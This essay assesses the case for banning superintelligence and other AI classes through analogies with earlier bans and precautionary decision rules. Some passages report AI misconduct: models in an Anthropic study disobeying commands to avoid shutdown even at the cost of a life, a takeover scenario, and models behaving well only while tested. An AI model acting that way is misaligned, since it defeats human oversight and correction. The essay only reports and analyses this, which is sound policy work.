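# Grounds for Banning a Class of AI Systems, and What Earlier Technology Bans Support

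## What it means to ban a kind of AI, and how an argument from earlier bans works

A ban on a class of AI systems forbids people to make, hold or use any system in that class, however careful they are. Campaigners, scientists and some legislators want such bans for superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks), autonomous weapons and some civilian uses. No government has yet banned superintelligence, though legislators introduced bills to do so in the British Parliament and the US Congress in September 2026.

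People who favour banning some kinds of AI often point to older bans. Most states have renounced biological weapons and nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and many forbid heritable gene editing (changes to embryos, eggs or sperm that later generations inherit). If those bans were right, they argue, a ban on some kinds of AI may be right for the same reasons. Whether that follows depends on what the reasons were and whether they apply to AI.

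### Bans, moratoriums and licences

An outright ban, or prohibition, leaves no way to get permission. A laboratory cannot apply for a permit to build a biological weapon, because no office issues one. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or after a set review. Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* reports that in May 2025 several scientific organisations, including the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing. A conditional ban has no set end date. It stays in force until stated conditions are met, which could happen soon or not at all.

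Licensing also starts from a default of "no", but an authority grants permission to each applicant who meets its requirements. A drug company, for example, must show that its own drug meets the requirements before selling it. A conditional ban can look similar, but its conditions concern the world at large, such as whether scientists agree on something. No single developer can satisfy them by being careful, and once they hold, the ban ends for everybody. A restriction on use is milder, such as a rule that lets anyone own a drone but forbids flying it next to a runway.

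A temporary moratorium can become an indefinite ban, and a licensing system can come to work like one. Matthew Barnett's essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* contrasts moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from one organism into another), with those that became indefinite bans, such as the ones on human cloning. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a complete phase-out. American law allows new nuclear plants to be licensed, but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, which Barnett attributes partly to regulators' power to keep adding requirements. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end.

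That range is a personal guess from 2023, and a few selected cases cannot show how often moratoriums become lasting bans. Still, anyone who supports a ban because it is short has reason to ask who will decide when it ends.

### Three ways to pick out a class

A ban also has to define what it covers. Lawmakers can base that definition on what a system can do, how it works, or what people use it for.

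Superintelligence is defined by capability, but developers may not know what a system can do until they have built it, by which time a ban on building it has failed. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, proposes a way round this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to cap the computation used to train and run a system, because inspectors can measure computation in advance. He admits that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He also cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI followed the same path, developers could soon build the systems a fixed cap was meant to prevent without exceeding it.

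The legal scholar Matthijs Maas calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification" in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023). It occurs when a law names a proxy for its goal and the proxy later stops matching that goal. One of his examples is the Outer Space Treaty, which bars nuclear weapons from orbit. The Soviet Union later developed a system that could carry them through space without technically putting them in orbit.

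Autonomous weapons are a class defined by function. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone may carry the same explosive and do the same damage, but it falls outside the class because a person chooses the target.

The European Union's existing ban on social scoring is defined by use. Social scoring means rating people by their conduct or character and then treating them worse because of the rating, often in unrelated parts of life. The software can be ordinary, and a bank might lawfully use much the same statistical model to rank loan applicants. Such a rule therefore bans the practice outright but only restricts how the software may be used.

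### From the pause letter to the Statement on Superintelligence

The campaign to prohibit superintelligence grew out of a smaller request. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, told the World Economic Forum that the pause was meant to let regulation catch up, since the technology was moving very fast and governments tend to move slowly. The laboratories did not stop, although the signatories had also called for governments to impose a moratorium in that case.

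The signatories also set a test for what should happen afterwards. Developers should build powerful systems only when "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". The American magazine Reason (2023) objected that this demands nearly perfect foresight, and that people are terrible at foresight, especially about disasters. It pointed to forecasts that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s and that global oil production would peak in 2006 and bring on war and starvation. Those are fair examples of failed forecasts, but if people forecast badly, a developer's forecast that a new system will do no harm also deserves little trust. The objection does show that the letter combined a moratorium, which had a minimum length, with a standing condition, which had no date.

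FLI's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, a condition the signatories call a broad consensus, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The length of the ban now depends mainly on these conditions, and the earlier six-month term is gone.

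FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists among the initial signatories the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories in total and calls the proposal a moratorium.

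This is a conditional ban in the terms set out above, since it has conditions and no date. Russell, who also signed the text, described it differently: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He presented it as a simple demand for adequate safety measures, for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. His description fits the first condition fairly well but not the second, because public buy-in is not a safety measure, and a system that every scientist judged safe would stay forbidden if the public did not want it. A company also could not meet the first condition in the way companies usually meet safety requirements, by showing a regulator that its own product passes. The signatories do not say who would declare that a consensus exists. Barnett saw no method by which anyone could prove a new AI system safe in a strict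 sense, and expected a pause that depended on such proof to continue by default. Consensus is a lower bar than proof, but it is unclear how much lower.

Even the boundary of the class is imprecise. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the Statement's accompanying paragraph of context, which instead describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A developer could build a system that meets the first definition well before building one that meets the second.

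FLI published a US opinion poll on the same day. In it, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. His conclusion goes further than the poll supports, because someone can oppose unregulated development and still want the US to build superintelligence first, under regulation.

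Hardin's release lists several worries behind the Statement, including lost jobs, lost liberties, the erosion of human dignity and control, threats to national security, and extinction. Bannon and Rice need not share any of them. Maas borrows the legal term "incompletely theorized agreement" to describe people agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Such an agreement is a good way to build a coalition, but it leaves open whether the ban is justified, because each worry is a separate ground that needs its own defence.

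### The argument from analogy

Earlier bans can supply part of that defence. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Feature F justified an earlier ban.
2. The AI class in question also has F.
3. No relevant difference between the two cases defeats the comparison.

If all three hold, F justifies a ban on the AI class, and the ground carries over.

Step 1 contains two claims: that the earlier ban was right, and that F made it right. The existence of a ban establishes neither. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and few people now cite that as a model. Even where a ban was plainly right, legislators may have adopted it for a different reason from the one that justifies it. Lobbying, scandal, the price of alternatives and the public mood at the time can all lead to a ban. Maas reports an argument that campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained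 ground by dwelling on the horror of the injuries, and that the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots". That horror helps explain why delegates voted as they did, but it justifies the bans only to the extent that the injuries really were worse than those inflicted by permitted weapons. The causes of earlier bans can help predict whether states will ban a class of AI, but whether they should depends on the grounds for the ban.

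Step 2 is a factual claim about AI, and it can be false. Maas collected 55 analogies that people have used for AI, including a brain, a weapon, electricity and a stochastic parrot. He warns that an analogy can miss a key trait of the technology or credit it with traits it lacks. Another analogy is also always available. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and these comparisons have very different implications for whether such weapons are legal. Maas advises people to stop looking for the correct metaphor and instead ask what other comparisons they could have chosen and what the chosen one hides.

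In his view a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more tenuous or less suited to a purpose. That seems right for metaphors, but an argument in the three steps above can be wrong, which is its advantage over a slogan. Nobody can check the claim that AI is like a nuclear weapon, but it is possible, at least in principle, to check whether an accident with a given kind of system would reach people in countries that had no say in it, as fallout from a nuclear test does.

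Most disputes arise at step 3. Any two technologies differ in many ways, but a difference counts only if it affects whether F still justifies a ban. For example, a warhead is metal and an AI model is a very long list of numbers. This difference does not matter in itself, but it does if the list can be copied in seconds and hidden anywhere, because a ban that cannot work is hard to justify on any ground. Even if F outweighed the small benefits lost to an earlier ban, it may not outweigh larger benefits lost to a new one.

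### A worked example: lead in petrol

From the 1920s, oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Cars spread the lead through the air, dust and soil in cities. American regulators began to cut the lead content in the 1970s, and the United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

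Three features together make a strong case that this was right. First, the harm was diffuse. Each car emitted only a trace of lead, so a child with lead in her blood could not identify the driver or refinery responsible and had no remedy in court. Second, children were harmed most, since they absorb more of the lead they swallow than adults do, and it impairs the developing brain at levels that cause no visible illness. Third, refiners could reach the same octane rating by other means at modest cost. The availability of substitutes mattered to regulators. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel, which regulators long tolerated because no unleaded fuel suited every engine.

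Concern about children's brains was only one cause of the phase-out of leaded petrol. American carmakers fitted catalytic converters from the 1975 model year to meet limits on smog-forming exhaust, and lead ruins a converter. Filling stations would therefore have had to stock unleaded petrol even without that concern, though regulators also acted on health grounds in the same decade. The converter is a large part of the history of the phase-out, but it contributes nothing to an argument about AI.

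Companion chatbots for children are one class of AI that could plausibly share the three features. Any harm would fall on children and would probably be diffuse, with a small effect on each of many users that no parent could confidently trace to one product. Substitutes exist, since a tutoring program can help with homework without posing as a friend. An advocate would still have to show that the chatbots cause harm. Researchers measured lead in children's blood and teeth and compared it with their test scores, and a ban on companion chatbots that relied on this precedent would need evidence of comparable quality.

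The ban on leaded petrol is a poor precedent for banning superintelligence. The feared harm is a catastrophe that would strike adults and children alike, and nobody can measure it in advance because the system does not exist. The two cases look similar only in their substitutes. Aguirre argues that controllable "Tool AI", which avoids combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, could deliver most of what people want from more powerful systems, though he grants that many of the results would probably come more slowly. Unleaded petrol took a car just as far without any delay, but a cure that arrives ten years late is a poorer substitute, at least for those who needed it in the meantime. A case for prohibiting superintelligence therefore has to draw on other bans.

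### Lists of technologies not pursued

Advocates of a ban also argue from the number of precedents. Aguirre says humanity has imposed limits on eugenics, the bioengineering of humans, space weapons, weapons of mass destruction more widely, nuclear technologies, and processes that damage the environment. He also says that armies have not bred cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. He uses these cases to answer the claim that smarter-than-human AI is inevitable. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes the same case with a longer list in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025). His examples include chlorofluorocarbons (the gases that damaged the ozone layer), human cloning, "weather warfare" and the roughly three dozen national nuclear weapons programmes, most of which governments abandoned.

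The items on the list differ in how far they were pursued. Nine states hold nuclear weapons. Many governments practised eugenics, with forced sterilisation, before they gave it up, so "declined to pursue" is the wrong description of that case. The main doubt is that people may have left some of these technologies alone because there was little demand for them. A cloned soldier would take some eighteen years to grow and would offer little advantage over an ordinary one. We therefore learn little from an army's decision not to clone soldiers about what it would do with something it badly wanted. Aguirre partly concedes this. He stresses that armies chose not to build supersoldiers rather than being stopped, and he admits that the record of preventing major powers from developing what they strongly desire "isn't great".

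AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to meet the doubt by counting only cases with strong demand. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology and held back because of downsides that would have fallen on others. In AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* the group reports three such cases that it has investigated:

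| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine) | Drug companies and ethics boards | For COVID-19, $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives |

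Each estimate spans a factor of ten, and the geoengineering figure is a projection. Even so, the estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that people only give up what they do not want. But few cases pass the stricter test. The same page lists chlorofluorocarbons, human genetic engineering and various weapons only as plausible cases that the group has not investigated, and advocates of an AI ban cite these precedents most.

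In an essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, Maas also asks whether people could delay or give up a powerful technology if safety required it. He thinks observers tend to undercount cases of restraint, because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace and later writers assume it would never have worked. He accepts that builders sometimes just judged a project unworkable or too expensive. He also notes that some conditions that helped in the past, such as a long period of development with nothing to sell, are weaker or missing for AI. AI companies have had products to sell at every stage.

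Demand for a technology affects whether a ban is justified as well as whether it is likely to succeed. Where few people wanted a technology, banning it gave up little, so even a weak ground was enough to justify the ban. Aguirre himself puts annual investment in advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars, so a ground that justified banning a technology few people wanted needs more support before it can justify banning advanced AI. Another problem is that the restraint in AI Impacts' strongest cases may have been wrong. If its estimate for vaccine challenge trials is even roughly right, holding back in 2020 led to at least a hundred thousand deaths that could have been avoided.

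## Possible catastrophe when the odds are unknown

The most serious objection to superintelligence is that it might kill everyone. Nobody can reliably say how likely that is, and a developer can fairly ask why a government should ban something so valuable because of a harm that is only possible. Advocates of a ban often answer with the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to withhold protection against serious harm. Versions of the principle differ greatly in what they require.

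### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". This is hard to disagree with, since people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire, but a government could accept Principle 15 and still reject a ban on superintelligence as too costly for the protection it gives.

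A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 went further, stating that whoever proposes an activity that threatens health or the environment "should bear the burden of proof". In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) distinguishes a weak version of the precautionary principle, on which uncertainty is no reason against precautions, from a strong version, on which it is a reason for them. The Statement on Superintelligence follows the strong version, because demanding a scientific consensus on safety puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence.

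The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the principle because "it leads in no direction at all". In a real dispute every option, including strict regulation and doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so anyone who applied the principle evenly would have to forbid them all. A ban on superintelligence also carries risks. It might push the work into secret military laboratories, or start a war if one power tried to enforce it against another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that superintelligence could reduce the danger from other technologies, such as synthetic biology. If so, a ban might leave people exposed to an engineered plague that AI would have stopped. If anyone whose proposal might do grave harm must first prove that it won't, the ban's supporters would have to rule out all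 these outcomes, which they cannot do.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people consider just some of the consequences. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and react to how bad an outcome would be while neglecting how likely it is. A campaigner who lists the ways AI could go wrong but leaves out the diseases it might cure makes this mistake, as does an enthusiast who lists only the cures.

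Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends a narrower precautionary principle: when an outcome could be catastrophic, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. People sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, even when the odds are low. Politicians also put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody can assign odds at all, a situation called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

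### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to say more exactly when the possibility of disaster is enough. He started from maximin, or the worst-case rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, as retold in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024), option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. B seems the sensible choice if the odds are unknown, but A might be better if the chance of being shot were one in ten million.

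Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used the same rule in his theory of justice. People should follow it when three things hold together:

1. They have no reliable information about the odds.
2. They care little for what they could gain above the minimum that the safe option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner also sets a threshold. The bad outcome must be realistic, so that nobody has to guard against every disaster that somebody can imagine.

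Critics reply that a rule this restricted is trivial. Sunstein says that if people can remove a possible catastrophe while giving up almost nothing, of course they should. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel makes a related complaint in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Gardiner meant his rule as a core that could be extended to harder cases, but several rival rules give the same answer in the easy cases it covers, so it gives little help in choosing between them once its conditions are loosened. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and argues that a handful of separate practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than any single rule.

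These are fair criticisms of Gardiner's rule as a general theory, but they matter less here because a trivial rule can still be correct. If superintelligence met all the rule's conditions, a ban would be justified even if the reasoning was obvious.

### A worked example

Suppose a government must either ban superintelligence or allow it. A ban scores 0, controllable superintelligence scores +100, and a catastrophe scores −10,000. These scores are invented, and they make the catastrophe a hundred times as bad as success is good.

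| Option | Superintelligence would be controllable | It would not be | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow | +100 | −10,000 | −10,000 |

Under the worst-case rule, the government bans superintelligence because 0 is better than −10,000, regardless of the probabilities. To find the expected value, the government multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, allowing superintelligence is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p*, or 100 − 10,100*p*. This is positive when *p* is below about 1% and negative when it is higher.

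Buchak takes a middle position, that a reasonable person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, while still counting the good ones. In one of her illustrations, she weights the better outcome by the square of its probability and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. With those weights, allowing superintelligence in this example is worth 10,100(1 − *p*)² − 10,000.

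| Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of allowing | Risk-weighted value of allowing | Choice under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +90 | +80 | Ban |
| 0.7% | +29 | −41 | Ban |
| 5% | −405 | −885 | Ban |

If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, only a follower of the worst-case rule would ban. At 0.7% Buchak's cautious chooser would too, and at 5% everyone would. Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that this chooser's kind of caution supports the precautionary principle better than unknown odds do. If she is right, an advocate of a ban needs to show only that the odds of catastrophe are not tiny, not that they are unknowable.

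The scores matter as much as the probability. If success were worth +1,000, the expected value would favour allowing superintelligence up to a probability of catastrophe of about 9%. If instead the catastrophe were worth minus one million, the threshold would fall to about 0.01%.

The argument also depends on the zeros in the ban's row. If a rival state could build the system in secret, the worst case under a ban is −10,000 as well, and the worst-case rule gives a tie. Steel's restatement of Gardiner's conditions addresses this by requiring that the precaution be sure to avert the catastrophe. A supporter of the ban can reply that it would at least make the catastrophe less likely. That may well be true, but it relies on probabilities, which are not part of the worst-case rule.

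### Does superintelligence meet the conditions?

The condition that the odds be unreliable seems mostly met. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often one goes wrong. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that such ignorance exists, because anyone who acts can be treated as having assigned odds to the outcome. Sunstein replies that his Labradors also act as if they had assigned odds to cars and strangers, and that this does not make the odds known.

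Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases where people can put limits on a probability but do not know where it lies between them. They can sometimes still decide without knowing the odds. For example, if a technology will cost $500 million and bring at least $600 million in benefits, banning it would be a mistake even if the exact benefit is unknown. This reasoning cannot settle whether to ban superintelligence, because the possible losses and the possible gains are both enormous.

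The condition about unacceptable outcomes is the easiest to meet. If extinction is a realistic result of building superintelligence, almost nobody could accept that outcome.

Most of the dispute is about the gains a ban would give up. Rawls's chooser cares "very little, if anything" for gains above the guaranteed minimum, but few people feel that way about an AI system that might cure cancer. Sunstein expects that removing AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains", and the philosopher Max More calls AI an "existential opportunity". For someone with a fatal illness, the minimum that a ban guarantees may be dying of that illness when expected.

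Advocates of a ban can reply that people would not lose much, citing Aguirre's claim that controllable Tool AI could supply most of the benefits of superintelligence. But nobody knows how much the tools could not deliver, and it is awkward to call the odds of disaster unknowable while confidently estimating what unbuilt tools will achieve.

They can also read the condition comparatively, as Gardiner did for climate change. He granted that cutting emissions would be expensive in absolute terms but thought the cost manageable, especially compared with the potential losses. On this reading, the gains from superintelligence could be huge yet small compared with the losses from extinction. This is the better reply, though it changes the rule. Weighing the size of the gains against the size of the losses is the kind of rough cost–benefit analysis without probabilities that Sunstein recommends.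 Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it.

Sunstein's clearest case for following the worst-case rule is one where the options differ greatly in their worst outcomes but not in their gains, and the precaution imposes little burden. Allowing superintelligence and banning it differ greatly in their worst outcomes, but if its promoters are even half right, the difference in gains is vast too. Sunstein still calls "strong protective measures" reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has unknown odds and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as an example, though strong measures need not amount to a ban.

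### Proportion and consistency

Steel defends the precautionary principle against the charge that it forbids everything. He argues that requiring a minimum standard of evidence for a harm is not enough, because the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm may also meet that standard. He therefore requires precautions to be proportionate, which means they must be both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also count against it. It is efficient if no less costly precaution is also consistent. Steel adds that comparing costs must not become an excuse for endless delay.

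The rule "if an activity might possibly cause irreversible harm, ban it" can't consistently support a ban on superintelligence, because enforcing the ban might possibly cause a nuclear war, so the rule would prohibit that too. An advocate can do better with a stricter rule that bans an activity if there is a worked-out mechanism, with some experimental support, by which it would end human life. Superintelligence may meet that standard, but enforcing the ban probably doesn't, since even a nuclear war over data centres would likely leave survivors.

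So a ban can pass Steel's consistency test, but its advocates have to commit to a standard of evidence and then meet it. They must also explain why a less burdensome measure, such as licensing, would protect people less.

### The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known attempt to supply such a mechanism in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They begin with how engineers grow modern AI, adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well rather than writing it line by line. Engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system trained to succeed at long, difficult tasks to behave as if it wants things, because such tasks require steady pursuit of a goal.

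Proponents of this argument say an AI system's goals will match its training target only loosely. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring and produced creatures who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. A far more intelligent system would have far more ways to achieve its goals, and they think it very unlikely that the best of these would involve keeping people alive and well. People would also be an obstacle, because they use matter and energy that the system could use and might build a rival to it.

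Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to win but do not claim to know how, much as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without predicting its moves. They also expect no second chance, because engineers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and their methods would then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, so their argument does not rest on unknown odds. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a supplement to their book, they write that the bar for state intervention should not be low but that superintelligence "easily clears any reasonable bar". Anyone who accepts their argument does not need the precautionary principle, because at such odds the expected value already favours a ban. The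 principle is for people who find the argument plausible but cannot tell whether it is right.

The steps are not equally strong. Few researchers would dispute that developers cannot reliably read a model's aims from its weights. The claim that loosely matched aims would almost certainly be lethal has much less support. Evolution could not inspect its products or plan ahead, whereas developers test their systems and retrain them when they misbehave. The argument depends on whether those corrections would still hold in a system much more capable than the ones engineers had tried them on, and the comparison with evolution cannot settle that.

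### What experts estimate

In 2023 AI Impacts ran the largest survey on the question. It contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5%. AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI systems, and their median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording evidently affected the answers.

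The Forecasting Research Institute used a different method in 2022. It had specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, debate one another for months. By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups' estimates were hardly any closer than before the debate.

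Both exercises predate the most capable systems of 2026. More recent estimates tend to come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI systems will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, though he called the risk from existing models low. He knows the technology well, but we cannot infer his colleagues' views from his estimate.

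In the worked example, the forecasters' estimate of 0.38% is below the point at which even Buchak's cautious chooser would ban, and the AI researchers' estimate of 5% is well above the point at which expected value favours a ban. The decision therefore depends on which experts are trusted. Forecasters with good records on elections and wars have not shown that they can predict extinction, and AI researchers are experts in building systems, which is a different skill from forecasting their effects.

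### Why sceptics think the scenario too speculative

Some sceptics, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that a superintelligent machine would have no drive for self-preservation unless somebody programmed one in. The usual answer is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal afterwards. A study that Anthropic published in June 2025 gives this answer some experimental support. In invented scenarios, models sometimes disobeyed direct commands in order to avoid shutdown or replacement, even when a person would die as a result, though nobody had programmed them to preserve themselves. Such contrived tests show that the behaviour can arise, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would.

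Others doubt that AI could pull so far ahead. The economist Robin Hanson has said that one AI could set off an explosive cycle of self-improvement only if it became vastly better at software innovation than the rest of the world combined, which he finds implausible. His objection applies to a sudden takeover by a single system and is weaker against a gradual loss of control to many systems.

Developers' rapid progress since 2023 has weakened one reason for dismissing the danger. That year, some researchers called it science fiction because they were confident that human-level AI was far off. But Geoffrey Hinton said the same year that he had cut his forecast from between twenty and fifty years to twenty or less.

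In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no tested theory from which to derive a figure. They are probably right about the estimates. Their point removes the argument for a ban based on those estimates, but it helps to meet a condition of the argument based on Gardiner's rule, which applies when estimates are unreliable.

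A sceptic needs to show that the scenario falls below Gardiner's threshold of realism. Some threshold is necessary. Sunstein imagines a society facing ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to eliminate. If it paid to remove even one, it might have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. He also notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has assigned a very low probability to something whose probability is supposed to be unknown.

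Extinction by AI seems to pass a modest threshold. It has a stated mechanism, parts of which researchers have observed in weaker systems, and hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a 2023 statement calling the risk a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. That is enough to justify some precautions, but it is weaker support for the precaution that would sacrifice the most. Past judgements of this kind also give reason for some humility. Gardiner offered genetically modified crops as a good case for his rule, and Sunstein thinks that example now looks badly out of date.

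### Chlorofluorocarbons: restriction before proof

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. Less ozone would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. The chemistry was sound in the laboratory, but nobody knew how much ozone the world would lose. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16%, and by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%.

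In 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring, which no model had predicted. Researchers disagreed about whether chlorine, air currents or the solar cycle was responsible. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before that dispute was settled. Aircraft were flying through the ozone hole that month, but the measurements that tied the loss to chlorine became public only after the signing. The protocol's preamble refers to "precautionary measures", and Buchak lists it among official texts that state the precautionary principle.

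The CFC precedent supports acting against a grave harm before the science is settled, provided there is a credible mechanism, and to that extent it applies to superintelligence. It offers much less support for an outright ban. In 1987, while the science was still in doubt, governments agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, with regular scientific reviews. They agreed in 1990 to a complete phase-out, after scientists had established that CFCs were destroying ozone. The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, calls for prohibition while the harm is still in doubt, to be lifted once there is proof of safety.

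The condition about gains was also far easier to meet. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, and users would accept ones that kept food cold and spray cans working. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans of restricting CFCs would be more than a hundred times the costs, so officials did not need the worst-case rule. Advocates of an AI ban have no comparable estimate.

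### Recombinant DNA: a pause that ended

The pause on recombinant DNA research, or gene splicing, is a closer parallel to AI, because scientists stopped work on a new technique before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. They often worked with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and some feared that a modified strain could escape and spread cancer or drug resistance. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to put off certain experiments, including adding genes from tumour viruses to bacteria, and researchers largely complied.

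In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded rules. The riskier an experiment seemed, the stronger the containment it needed, and the most dangerous ones remained off limits. As part of the containment, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976.

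Evidence of safety then accumulated. British researchers found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* died out within days in the human gut. Specialists in infectious disease concluded at a 1977 meeting that the strain could not plausibly become an epidemic germ. American scientists spliced the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and went further in the following years.

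James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the pause as a mistake, because the danger had turned out to be imaginary. But it can be reasonable to take a precaution that later proves unnecessary, as most fire insurance does. The pause also disrupted little research, since it covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted less than a year.

### What evidence could settle the matter for AI?

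The biologists could lift their restrictions because they had found a safe way to study the danger. They could learn about the organisms they worried about by studying a weakened strain in a sealed laboratory, and a mistake would have harmed few people. The nearest equivalent for AI is a weaker model in an isolated computing environment. But Yudkowsky and Soares deny that success with weak systems tells us much about strong ones, and their argument depends on this claim. A capable model, unlike a bacterium, may also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

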